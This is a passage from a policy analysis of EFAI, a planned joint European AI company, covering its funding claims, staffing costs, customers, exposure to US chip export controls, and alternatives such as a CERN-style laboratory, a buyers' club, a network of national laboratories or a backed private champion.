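Reports differ on the sites' planned size. McNeil gives a figure of at least 100,000 chips each, which would mean at least 700,000 across all seven. Oracle's order for Abilene alone is for more than half that many. The European chips will probably be newer and faster, but researchers, start-ups and cloud firms will share them, whereas OpenAI does not have to share Abilene with competitors.

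### How a billion euros can include no new public cash

Officials have good reason to announce the largest total they can defend, because large figures reassure investors, and the press rarely checks them later. In February 2025 the EU announced €200 billion for AI, which Warso and Keseru call a "mobilization target". Private investors had offered €150 billion of it. Such a target combines money governments have budgeted, money they hope to budget, and money companies may spend if they expect a profit, including some they would have spent anyway.

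EFAI's "over €1 billion" seems to be a mixture of this kind. At $1.50 an hour, five years of the promised computing time would be worth about €660 million. With the €800 million of private money, that makes almost €1.5 billion, so the announced total could include no public cash. The states have not yet set their individual contributions, according to Paperjam's *IA*. They may also supply hours on machines they had already bought through EuroHPC, in which case the same chips would appear in two announcements.

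Contributed computing time is still valuable, because a laboratory would otherwise have to rent it. But the laboratory can't pay researchers with GPU-hours, and it can't spend a private pledge until the money arrives.

McNeil cites a Commission report that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. This adds relatively little to the cost of AI computing. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts with cooling, so raising the price of power from 5 to 15 cents a kilowatt-hour would add 14 cents to an hourly rental price of $1.50, or about 9%. Waiting several years for a grid connection would be a bigger problem.

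### What could it pay its researchers?

In 2025 Meta offered the researcher Matt Deitke about $250 million over four years, according to the New York Times. That one package would use a third of EFAI's private money each year. Such offers are rare, but ordinary pay at the leading companies is also far above public-sector salaries. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

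Public employers are often not allowed to pay salaries close to those at private AI companies. In Germany, organisations that depend mainly on federal money generally cannot pay their staff more than comparable federal employees, and the normal pay scale ends at around €100,000 a year. Germany relaxed this rule for SPRIND in 2023. EFAI is not planned as an EU institution, so it should have some freedom over salaries, unless its statutes or the host country's rules restrict it.

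If EFAI spent half of its €160 million a year on research staff, it could employ 80 people at a total cost of €1 million each, or 400 at €200,000. Because the states supply the computing, it can spend a larger share of its cash on people than a start-up that rents its chips. Two hundred researchers would have 57 chips each, which very few universities could offer.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can recruit good people for less than AI companies pay. It has paid researchers up to about £145,000, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind after working at OpenAI. But the institute mostly tests models built by others, and its staff can do important work without one of the world's largest clusters. Engineers who want to train a frontier model need such a cluster, and fewer employers have one.

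Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" leading researchers with good salaries, a worthwhile mission and enough computing power. They point out that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite its chips and data, partly because it lacked enough top researchers, which is a reason to take pay seriously. Their count of 87 researchers with ties to other countries comes from a list of the most-cited scholars who tag themselves "machine learning" on Google Scholar. Researchers with long careers and published ideas tend to have more citations, but citations are a poor guide to who can keep 10,000 chips working through a three-month training run.

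EFAI will also compete for staff in Europe. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs in Paris to develop models of the physical world, which EFAI also plans to study. AMI raised about $1 billion in March 2026, more than EFAI's private partners have pledged over five years, and it can offer employees shares.

### Who would buy the model?

Mistral has already tested European demand. Its chatbot has attracted few consumers, but it has done better with organisations that want control over their data. The shipping company CMA CGM agreed in 2025 to spend €100 million with Mistral over five years. In January 2026, Mistral and the French defence ministry announced that the armed forces had signed a framework agreement with the company. Mistral's annualised revenue passed $400 million in early 2026, about twenty times what it was a year earlier, while OpenAI's had passed $20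 billion by the end of 2025. McNeil's verdict that Mistral has not kept pace with its American and Chinese rivals is fair, but its growth shows that it has found customers.

A joint company would compete with Mistral for the same customers. It could take sales from Mistral without increasing the total that Europeans spend on European models, and France would then co-own a rival to a company it protects. The joint company would do more good if it supplied a base model to Mistral and similar firms, as Tan and colleagues propose, though those firms would pay for the model only if it saved them a training run.

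Governments could be the first customers. If the member states bought €10-a-month subscriptions for ten million public employees, the company would earn €1.2 billion a year before the cost of running the model. That would support a serious developer, although not one at the frontier.

European procurement law makes such an arrangement harder. Public bodies can buy without a tender from a company they jointly control, but only if more than 80% of its work is for them and, with narrow exceptions, private investors hold no stake. A company with private shareholders or many commercial customers would have to bid against Microsoft and Google for government contracts. The founders would have to choose between getting public contracts without a tender and selling widely to firms. EFAI does not face this choice yet because it has nothing to sell.

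### Chips that need American permission

The company will train its models on American-designed chips, whatever its customers want. An American rule from January 2025 showed how access to these chips could divide a European partnership.

A Biden administration rule sorted countries into three groups and let only 18 close allies buy advanced chips largely without limits. Of EFAI's seven founders, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were among the 18, but Luxembourg and Poland were not. The rule also covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including some models trained abroad on American-designed chips. EFAI could reach that level with a little over eight months of its computing time. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

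The pressure continued in August 2025, when President Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American firms. The same month, the EU said in a joint trade statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

Supporters of a joint company have a more recent example from 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

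The episode is good evidence that Washington can interrupt access to a model at short notice, but weaker evidence that building another model is the best protection. The interruption lasted 19 days, and a customer could have prepared for it by keeping a second supplier or a downloaded model ready. A joint company would protect its members for longer, because chips already in a European data centre keep working after exports stop, but it could not expand. If its rivals doubled their computing power each year, a two-year ban would reduce its capacity relative to theirs to a quarter of what it had been.

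Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the American chip industry depends on them. But cutting off ASML's exports would also stop production of the chips Europe needs, and the Netherlands would bear most of the losses from a threat made on behalf of all seven founders. The European Commission hopes that orders from the gigafactories will encourage firms to design AI processors in the EU and eventually to make them there, but that will take years. The plant that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is building in Dresden with European partners will make chips several generations behind those used to train frontier models.

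### Offers to single members

Even without a ban, a foreign supplier could weaken the company by making individual members a better offer. In May 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments local data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to their languages and public services. Estonia agreed to use ChatGPT in its secondary schools. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector that would run on 4,000 chips in Germany.

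Such an offer can benefit the country that accepts it while damaging the partnership. Suppose seven members split a fixed budget of €700 million a year equally, and each values the joint model at €120 million.

| Members that stay | Payment by each | Net gain for each |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | €100 million | €20 million |
| 6 | €117 million | €3 million |
| 5 | €140 million | −€20 million |

If a supplier drew two members away, the other five would have a reason to stop taking part too. The supplier would only have to offer each of the two discounts or local investment worth slightly more than the €20 million a year that each gained from membership. That is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue.

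The members could commit their payments for several years, so that a member that accepted OpenAI's offer would still owe its share. They don't have to forbid one another from buying American models, which would be costly and probably unenforceable. Germany already combines American services with its own SPRIND programme and EFAI. This is a problem for EFAI only if Germany treats its contribution as the easiest of the three to cut.

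### The trade war over Airbus

The United States could also retaliate against products unrelated to AI, as it did against products unrelated to aircraft in the Airbus dispute. In October 2004 it ended the 1992 agreement on aircraft subsidies and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about launch aid for Airbus. The European Union filed its own complaint about American support for Boeing.

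The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2011 that European launch aid had caused Boeing to lose sales, although it rejected an earlier finding that some of the loans were illegal export subsidies. In 2018 it found that the EU had still not corrected the harm done by aid for the A380 and the newer A350. In October 2019 a WTO arbitrator allowed the United States to impose tariffs on about $7.5 billion of European imports a year, the largest such award in the organisation's history. Boeing received no money from the award.

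The United States put a 10% tariff on European aircraft, which it later raised to 15%, and a 25% tariff on goods such as wine, cheese and whisky. Italian Parmesan producers also faced tariffs, although Italy did not own any part of Airbus. A year later the WTO allowed the EU to retaliate against almost $4 billion of American trade because of the subsidies to Boeing. In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years, and Britain reached a similar truce with the United States.

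The first tariffs arrived 15 years after the complaint, and by then Airbus was delivering more aircraft than Boeing. An AI company might not be covered by the same rules. The WTO's subsidy agreement applies to goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, for which the subsidy rules are much weaker. The Appellate Body has also been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

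Weaker rules would not necessarily protect the company, because the United States can impose tariffs under its own laws, and does so far faster than a WTO case allows. If those tariffs hit cheese, producers in a country outside the partnership might ask their government to oppose the company in Brussels. This pressure is likely if the company starts to take business from American developers, but a small research laboratory is much less likely to provoke it.

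### What a model behind the frontier would have to do

Abecassis and colleagues respond to doubts about scale by arguing that a partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence". They say even partial success would bring researchers home, produce good data and teach governments how to use AI. But they also write that only frontier-competitive capabilities would reduce the members' exposure to dependency and weakness. Both statements can be right if they refer to different dangers. An adequate model can keep a tax office working when an American supplier withdraws, but it will not help much against an opponent whose stronger model finds flaws in the members' military networks.

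The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the best evidence that a developer can compete on a smaller budget. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, was close to the leading models of the time, and DeepSeek reported that the final training took 2.8 million GPU-hours. EFAI would have about 36 times as many every year. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, and its team already had years of practice with its own cluster. A newcomer with the same number of chips would probably get less from them at first.

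EFAI could justify its cost with one important method, even if it never released a competitive model. A method that made training ten times more efficient would still leave EFAI behind rivals with 30 times its computing power, and if EFAI published it, those rivals could use it too. The founders would have to count it as a success if others used the method to build the best models.

In practice, the company's model would need to beat the best free one on work the members care about, such as Finnish medical records or Polish court documents, and be reliable enough for a hospital or court to depend on. It might also save money for people who never use it, by pushing down the price of other models. If public bodies and firms in the member states spend €5 billion a year on American models, a credible alternative that lowered prices by 5% would save them €250 million a year.

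The company would also need to be able to replace a foreign service quickly. Doing so takes less computing than training a model. Suppose ten million public employees each make 20 requests in an eight-hour day, and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its servers generated about 1,850 tokens a second per chip. At that speed, generating the answers would take roughly 3,800 chips, a third of EFAI's planned capacity. AI agents that work for hours on a single task would need far more, so the members would have to decide which services to protect. They could test the replacement by having a few ministries use only the joint model for one week each year.

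## Would another form of cooperation avoid these problems?

States that want dependable AI services or better AI research do not have to own a company together. They have at least four alternatives:

- a treaty laboratory like CERN, which member states fund and govern directly;
- a buyers' club, whose members promise to buy from existing firms;
- a network of national laboratories that share models and computing time;
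- one private champion, which several states support in return for guaranteed access.

### How CERN works

CERN, near Geneva, mainly provides particle physicists with machines too expensive for one country, as Chatham House explains. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and by 2025 it had 25 members.

Each CERN member pays according to its net national income, averaged over recent years. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the budget. Members therefore do not bargain over shares every year, and a member cannot pay less because its physicists used the machines less. A member that wants to save money has to leave. Austria's science minister announced in May 2009 that the country would leave to save about €20 million a year, but the chancellor overruled him within two weeks.

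CERN's Council, where each member has one vote, sets policy, adopts the budget and decides the size of the staff. But under the treaty, only the countries that pay for a supplementary programme may vote on it (FCDO, 1960). A simple majority settles most matters. Others, such as the finance committee's terms of reference, need two-thirds of all members (CERN, *Mandat du Comité des finances*, 2022). Admitting a new member takes a unanimous vote, and every member must accept a change to the treaty. No single member can veto the budget, although Germany and Britain managed to delay the Large Hadron Collider.

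Giving each member one vote is easier to accept among 25 members than among seven. If EFAI's founders contributed in proportion to national income, Germany, France and Italy would provide about 80% of the money, but the other four members (the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg) could outvote them.

CERN's director-general runs the laboratory, and the treaty forbids the director-general and staff to take instructions from any government. The *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention* requires the director-general to send the Council detailed budget estimates by 1 September each year. The governments still control the total budget, but they vote on a plan that one person has drawn up for the whole laboratory.

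CERN was nearly split between two sites. In the 1960s its physicists wanted a much larger accelerator, which seemed to need a second laboratory. The original treaty provided for only one, so the Council recommended amendments in December 1967, which took effect in January 1971, according to CERN's *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* (1953). Meanwhile, Britain pulled out of the project and five other countries offered rival sites. John Adams, the British engineer in charge, ended the contest in 1970 by proposing to build the machine beside the existing laboratory, where it would cost less, and Britain then rejoined.

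The founding treaty came into force faster than the amendments, but it still took 15 months after opening for signature in July 1953. The founders limited the delay by setting up a provisional council in 1952, and builders broke ground in Geneva before the treaty took effect.

### Would having nothing to sell doom an AI laboratory?

CERN has no commercial product, so it avoids several of the quarrels that a joint company would face. It has no revenue to divide, and no member's national champion loses customers to it. Its treaty excludes military work and requires it to publish its results, so members have no reason to argue over secrecy or exports. Physicists can analyse the data at their home universities, so every member gets something for its money. Governments still compete, but mainly for construction contracts.

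Tan and colleagues credit transparent governance at CERN and the European Space Agency with sustaining political and financial commitment. But when they compare ways of obtaining frontier AI, they give "CERN for AI" proposals full marks for public value and sovereignty and still reject them as uncompetitive, with the comment "Wrong incentives for product. Limited access to capital."

The brief argues that a laboratory funded by ministries loses nothing if nobody uses its model. Its researchers advance by publishing, and it cannot sell shares when a promising method suddenly needs ten times the computing power. A co-author adds in the Gulf Times that Europe's laboratories already collaborate but have no coordinated product strategy or clear route to the market.

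Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989, and in 1993 CERN let anyone use the software for free. The decision helped the web spread, but American companies built most of the large businesses on it, and CERN's member states gained no advantage over anyone else.

CERN could also do without customers because the physicists who use its machines help design the experiments and notice at once if something is wrong. A laboratory making models for hospitals would have to find such users outside the organization. The objection is therefore strong against a public laboratory meant to win market share, but much weaker against one that looks for new methods, which other researchers can judge.

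### The "CERN for AI" design

The Centre for Future Generations has tried to answer these criticisms in two reports. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimate that their proposed institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The money would buy about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, each containing two chips, and pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. All the researchers would work in one place, and the chips would be housed on no more than five campuses. EFAI's announced funding is about a thirtieth of the estimated cost.

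CFG wants the laboratory to run three to ten programmes on neglected methods, all aimed at trustworthy AI, rather than have Europe copy the American companies. It says the laboratory could count as a success even if only about a tenth of its programmes met their goals, and that at least a quarter of its resources should go to basic research.

CFG separates strategy from daily management to avoid slow decisions. Each member state would have one representative on the board, with votes partly weighted by how much each state pays, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director and approve the largest releases but have no say in day-to-day operations. The executive director could hire and dismiss the other directors but could not add layers of management without the board's permission.

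Programme directors below them would have the kind of freedom that DARPA, the American defence research agency, gives its own. Each would spend three months defending a plan before independent experts, then run the programme for five to seven years. CFG would keep governments out of programme funding because they might favour projects that help their own industries. Extra checks, agreed in advance, would take effect once models reach certain levels of danger.

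The plan resembles CERN more in name than in rules. CFG rejects a treaty organisation as too slow to set up and prefers a Joint Undertaking like EuroHPC, which it says was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. EuroHPC did legally exist by then, but the Commission ran it until September 2020, almost two years later. CFG calls EuroHPC's administrative problems a "cautionary tale". EuroHPC had only 36 staff in 2023, a shortfall it attributed to having few administrators and difficulty recruiting rare specialists.

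The laboratory would publish harmless models, license riskier ones to approved firms and run the most dangerous itself. Licensing would raise money and bring firms closer to the research, which partly answers Tan and colleagues. But it would also reintroduce disputes that CERN avoids, such as which states' firms receive licences and who decides that a model is too dangerous to publish.

The essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a new laboratory would stay two to three generations behind the leading developers unless they paused. In the Science|Business article *The European Commission is playing with words*, Holger Hoos, who also worked on the *Blueprint*, and Morten Irgens complain that the Commission's own initiatives fall far short of what scientists asked for.

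### Buying together

A buyers' club would use money that governments already spend. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Half a per cent of that is €10 billion, as much as all the public money on offer for the gigafactories.

Under the proposal, Europe, Japan and South Korea would each commit a fixed share of their purchasing in certain categories, such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, for a fixed period. Suppliers from each could bid for contracts in the others. A firm with a signed order can borrow against it, much as Airbus could with its launch orders. Governments pay only for what the firm delivers, and they would not need a common treasury or an agreement on where to build a factory.

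Brookings recommends using the club to finance industrial and physical AI in places such as hospitals, ports and power grids, where a government may refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it is. It would not use the club to finance a rival to ChatGPT, because cheap Chinese open-weight models weaken the case for one.

The EU tried joint buying on a large scale in 2020, when the Commission negotiated Covid-19 vaccine contracts for all 27 members. Small countries got the same terms as Germany. But AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million doses in the first quarter of 2021 instead of the promised 120 million. Europe recovered by the summer because it had ordered from several suppliers. A group of states that relied on one AI company would have no other supplier if that company failed to deliver.

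Buying together would also leave the members dependent on the companies that supply their suppliers. Brookings proposes building the first project around Noetra, a Japanese developer that plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The members would argue less about how to divide the work but more about which products qualify. For example, the French government might count a French model running on Microsoft's servers as European, while the German government might not. Governments could also count purchases they would have made anyway, which would give suppliers no new demand.

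World trade rules on public procurement limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so Brookings would rely on the security exceptions in those rules. Brookings doesn't expect purchasing alone to be enough, and its proposal also includes shared training runs and computing. It estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars and leaves open whether the members will eventually need a joint company.

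### Sharing between national laboratories

In a network, each country pays for its own laboratory. The laboratories exchange models, data and test results, and lend one another computing time for large experiments. In a small example cited by Abecassis and colleagues, the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are working on ways to train a model on data that stays in each country. Taylor and Tan make a more ambitious proposal in *AI Multilateralism*. A small coalition would jointly own computing and models and test them over 36 months on tasks such as biosecurity monitoring.

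The Human Genome Project shows how well a network can perform. Twenty centres in six countries sequenced human DNA, shared new results within a day, and finished in 2003, ahead of schedule. But the centres could divide the genome by chromosome and join the pieces afterwards, whereas a single pre-training run cannot be divided in this way.

European language models have had less success. Juijn and colleagues describe ALT-EDIC, in which 16 member states planned language models with a total budget of under €100 million, about €6 million per state. They consider this budget unrealistic for competitive models, and add that large multilingual models have repeatedly beaten smaller ones made for a single language. OpenEuroLLM has had similar difficulty building a large model.

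A network of laboratories is cheap to start and easy to leave. It suits running safety tests, sharing data and comparing methods. Its weakness is that a laboratory can download everyone else's work while reserving its own chips for domestic projects.

### Backing one private champion

Several governments could instead support one existing firm, such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, with loans and computing time. In return, the firm would reserve capacity for them and deposit its model weights with a trustee, who would release the weights if the firm failed or cut off service. The governments would also need the right to block a foreign takeover.

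The chipmakers Intel, TSMC and Samsung did something similar in 2012, when they together bought 23% of ASML and promised €1.38 billion for its research into more advanced machines for printing chips. They received almost no voting rights, so ASML's managers stayed in charge. The machines went into mass production about seven years later, and other customers could buy them too. But the funders all needed the same machine, while governments may want different things from an AI model.

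Governments would first have to agree on a firm, and each country with a developer would prefer its own. Even then, the firm's home government could override the firm's promises. In March 2020, France requisitioned masks and Germany restricted their export, even to other EU countries. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Brookings explains that the order covered only foreign nationals, but the company could not check nationality in real time.

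Belfield proposes that the United States lead a partnership of allies and companies, with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. This would avoid the problem of scale and probably produce a stronger model than the other arrangements would, but it would leave the allies dependent on the government whose power over access worries them.

### The five forms compared

The ratings assume that the company keeps its weights closed and that the treaty laboratory follows CERN's rules.

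| | Joint company | Treaty laboratory | Buyers' club | Network of laboratories | Private champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Medium: slow to found, faster if managers are free to act | Slow: each state must ratify the treaty | Medium: the budgets exist, but tenders take time | Fast to start, slow to build a large model: nobody is in charge | Fast: the firm already has staff and a product |
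| Exposure to vetoes | High: owners usually insist on approving budgets and sites | Medium: majorities decide most matters, but large payers can hold out | Low: each state signs its own contracts | Low: each laboratory decides for itself | Medium: funders have few vetoes, but the home state can stop exports |
| Free-riding | Medium: the company can refuse service to states that do not pay | Medium: income fixes members' payments, but outsiders read the results | Medium: states can relabel old purchases | High: a laboratory can take models and lend nothing | Medium: states may wait for the home government to pay |
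| Capture | High: owners' firms may be its partners and rivals | Low: it has little to sell apart from supply contracts | High: suppliers gain from writing the buying rules | Low: there is hardly any common budget | High: funders cannot easily replace the firm |
| Ease of exit | Hard: members share debts, staff and data centres | Medium: a member can give notice but loses the machine | Easy: a state stops when its contracts end | Very easy: each keeps its own laboratory | Medium: customers can switch, but lenders may lose money |
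| Control over the model | High: the owners choose what to train | Medium: members set the programme, but anyone can use the results | Low: suppliers own the models | High, but only over small models | Low: access depends on a contract and the home state |

### Where the risks go

The buyers' club and the private champion make responsibility clearer. If a model causes harm, the firm that made it is the provider under the AI Act, and a regulator can fine it without seven governments having to pay. Governments that depend on the firm may still hesitate to punish it. A network makes responsibility harder to assign, because any laboratory can release a shared model and the others can't stop it.

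None of the alternatives makes frontier training cheaper. A treaty laboratory or a champion would need the same chips and the same billions as a jointly owned company. A buyers' club would pay for training through the price of its contracts, where voters are less likely to notice the cost. A network would avoid the expense only if it did not attempt the largest training runs.

The United States could also put pressure on any form of cooperation. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. According to Brookings, the draft warned that membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with those of the United States. The draft did not name China, so its wording could cover a joint company or a buyers' club. It is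 unclear whether the State Department sent the letter.

Governments can also combine these forms. EFAI could license a promising model to several European firms, and its seven founders could promise to buy the resulting services. The firms would supply the product skills that Tan and colleagues find missing in public laboratories, and EFAI could stay a research body. But the founders would have to choose the firms, and France would probably want Mistral included.
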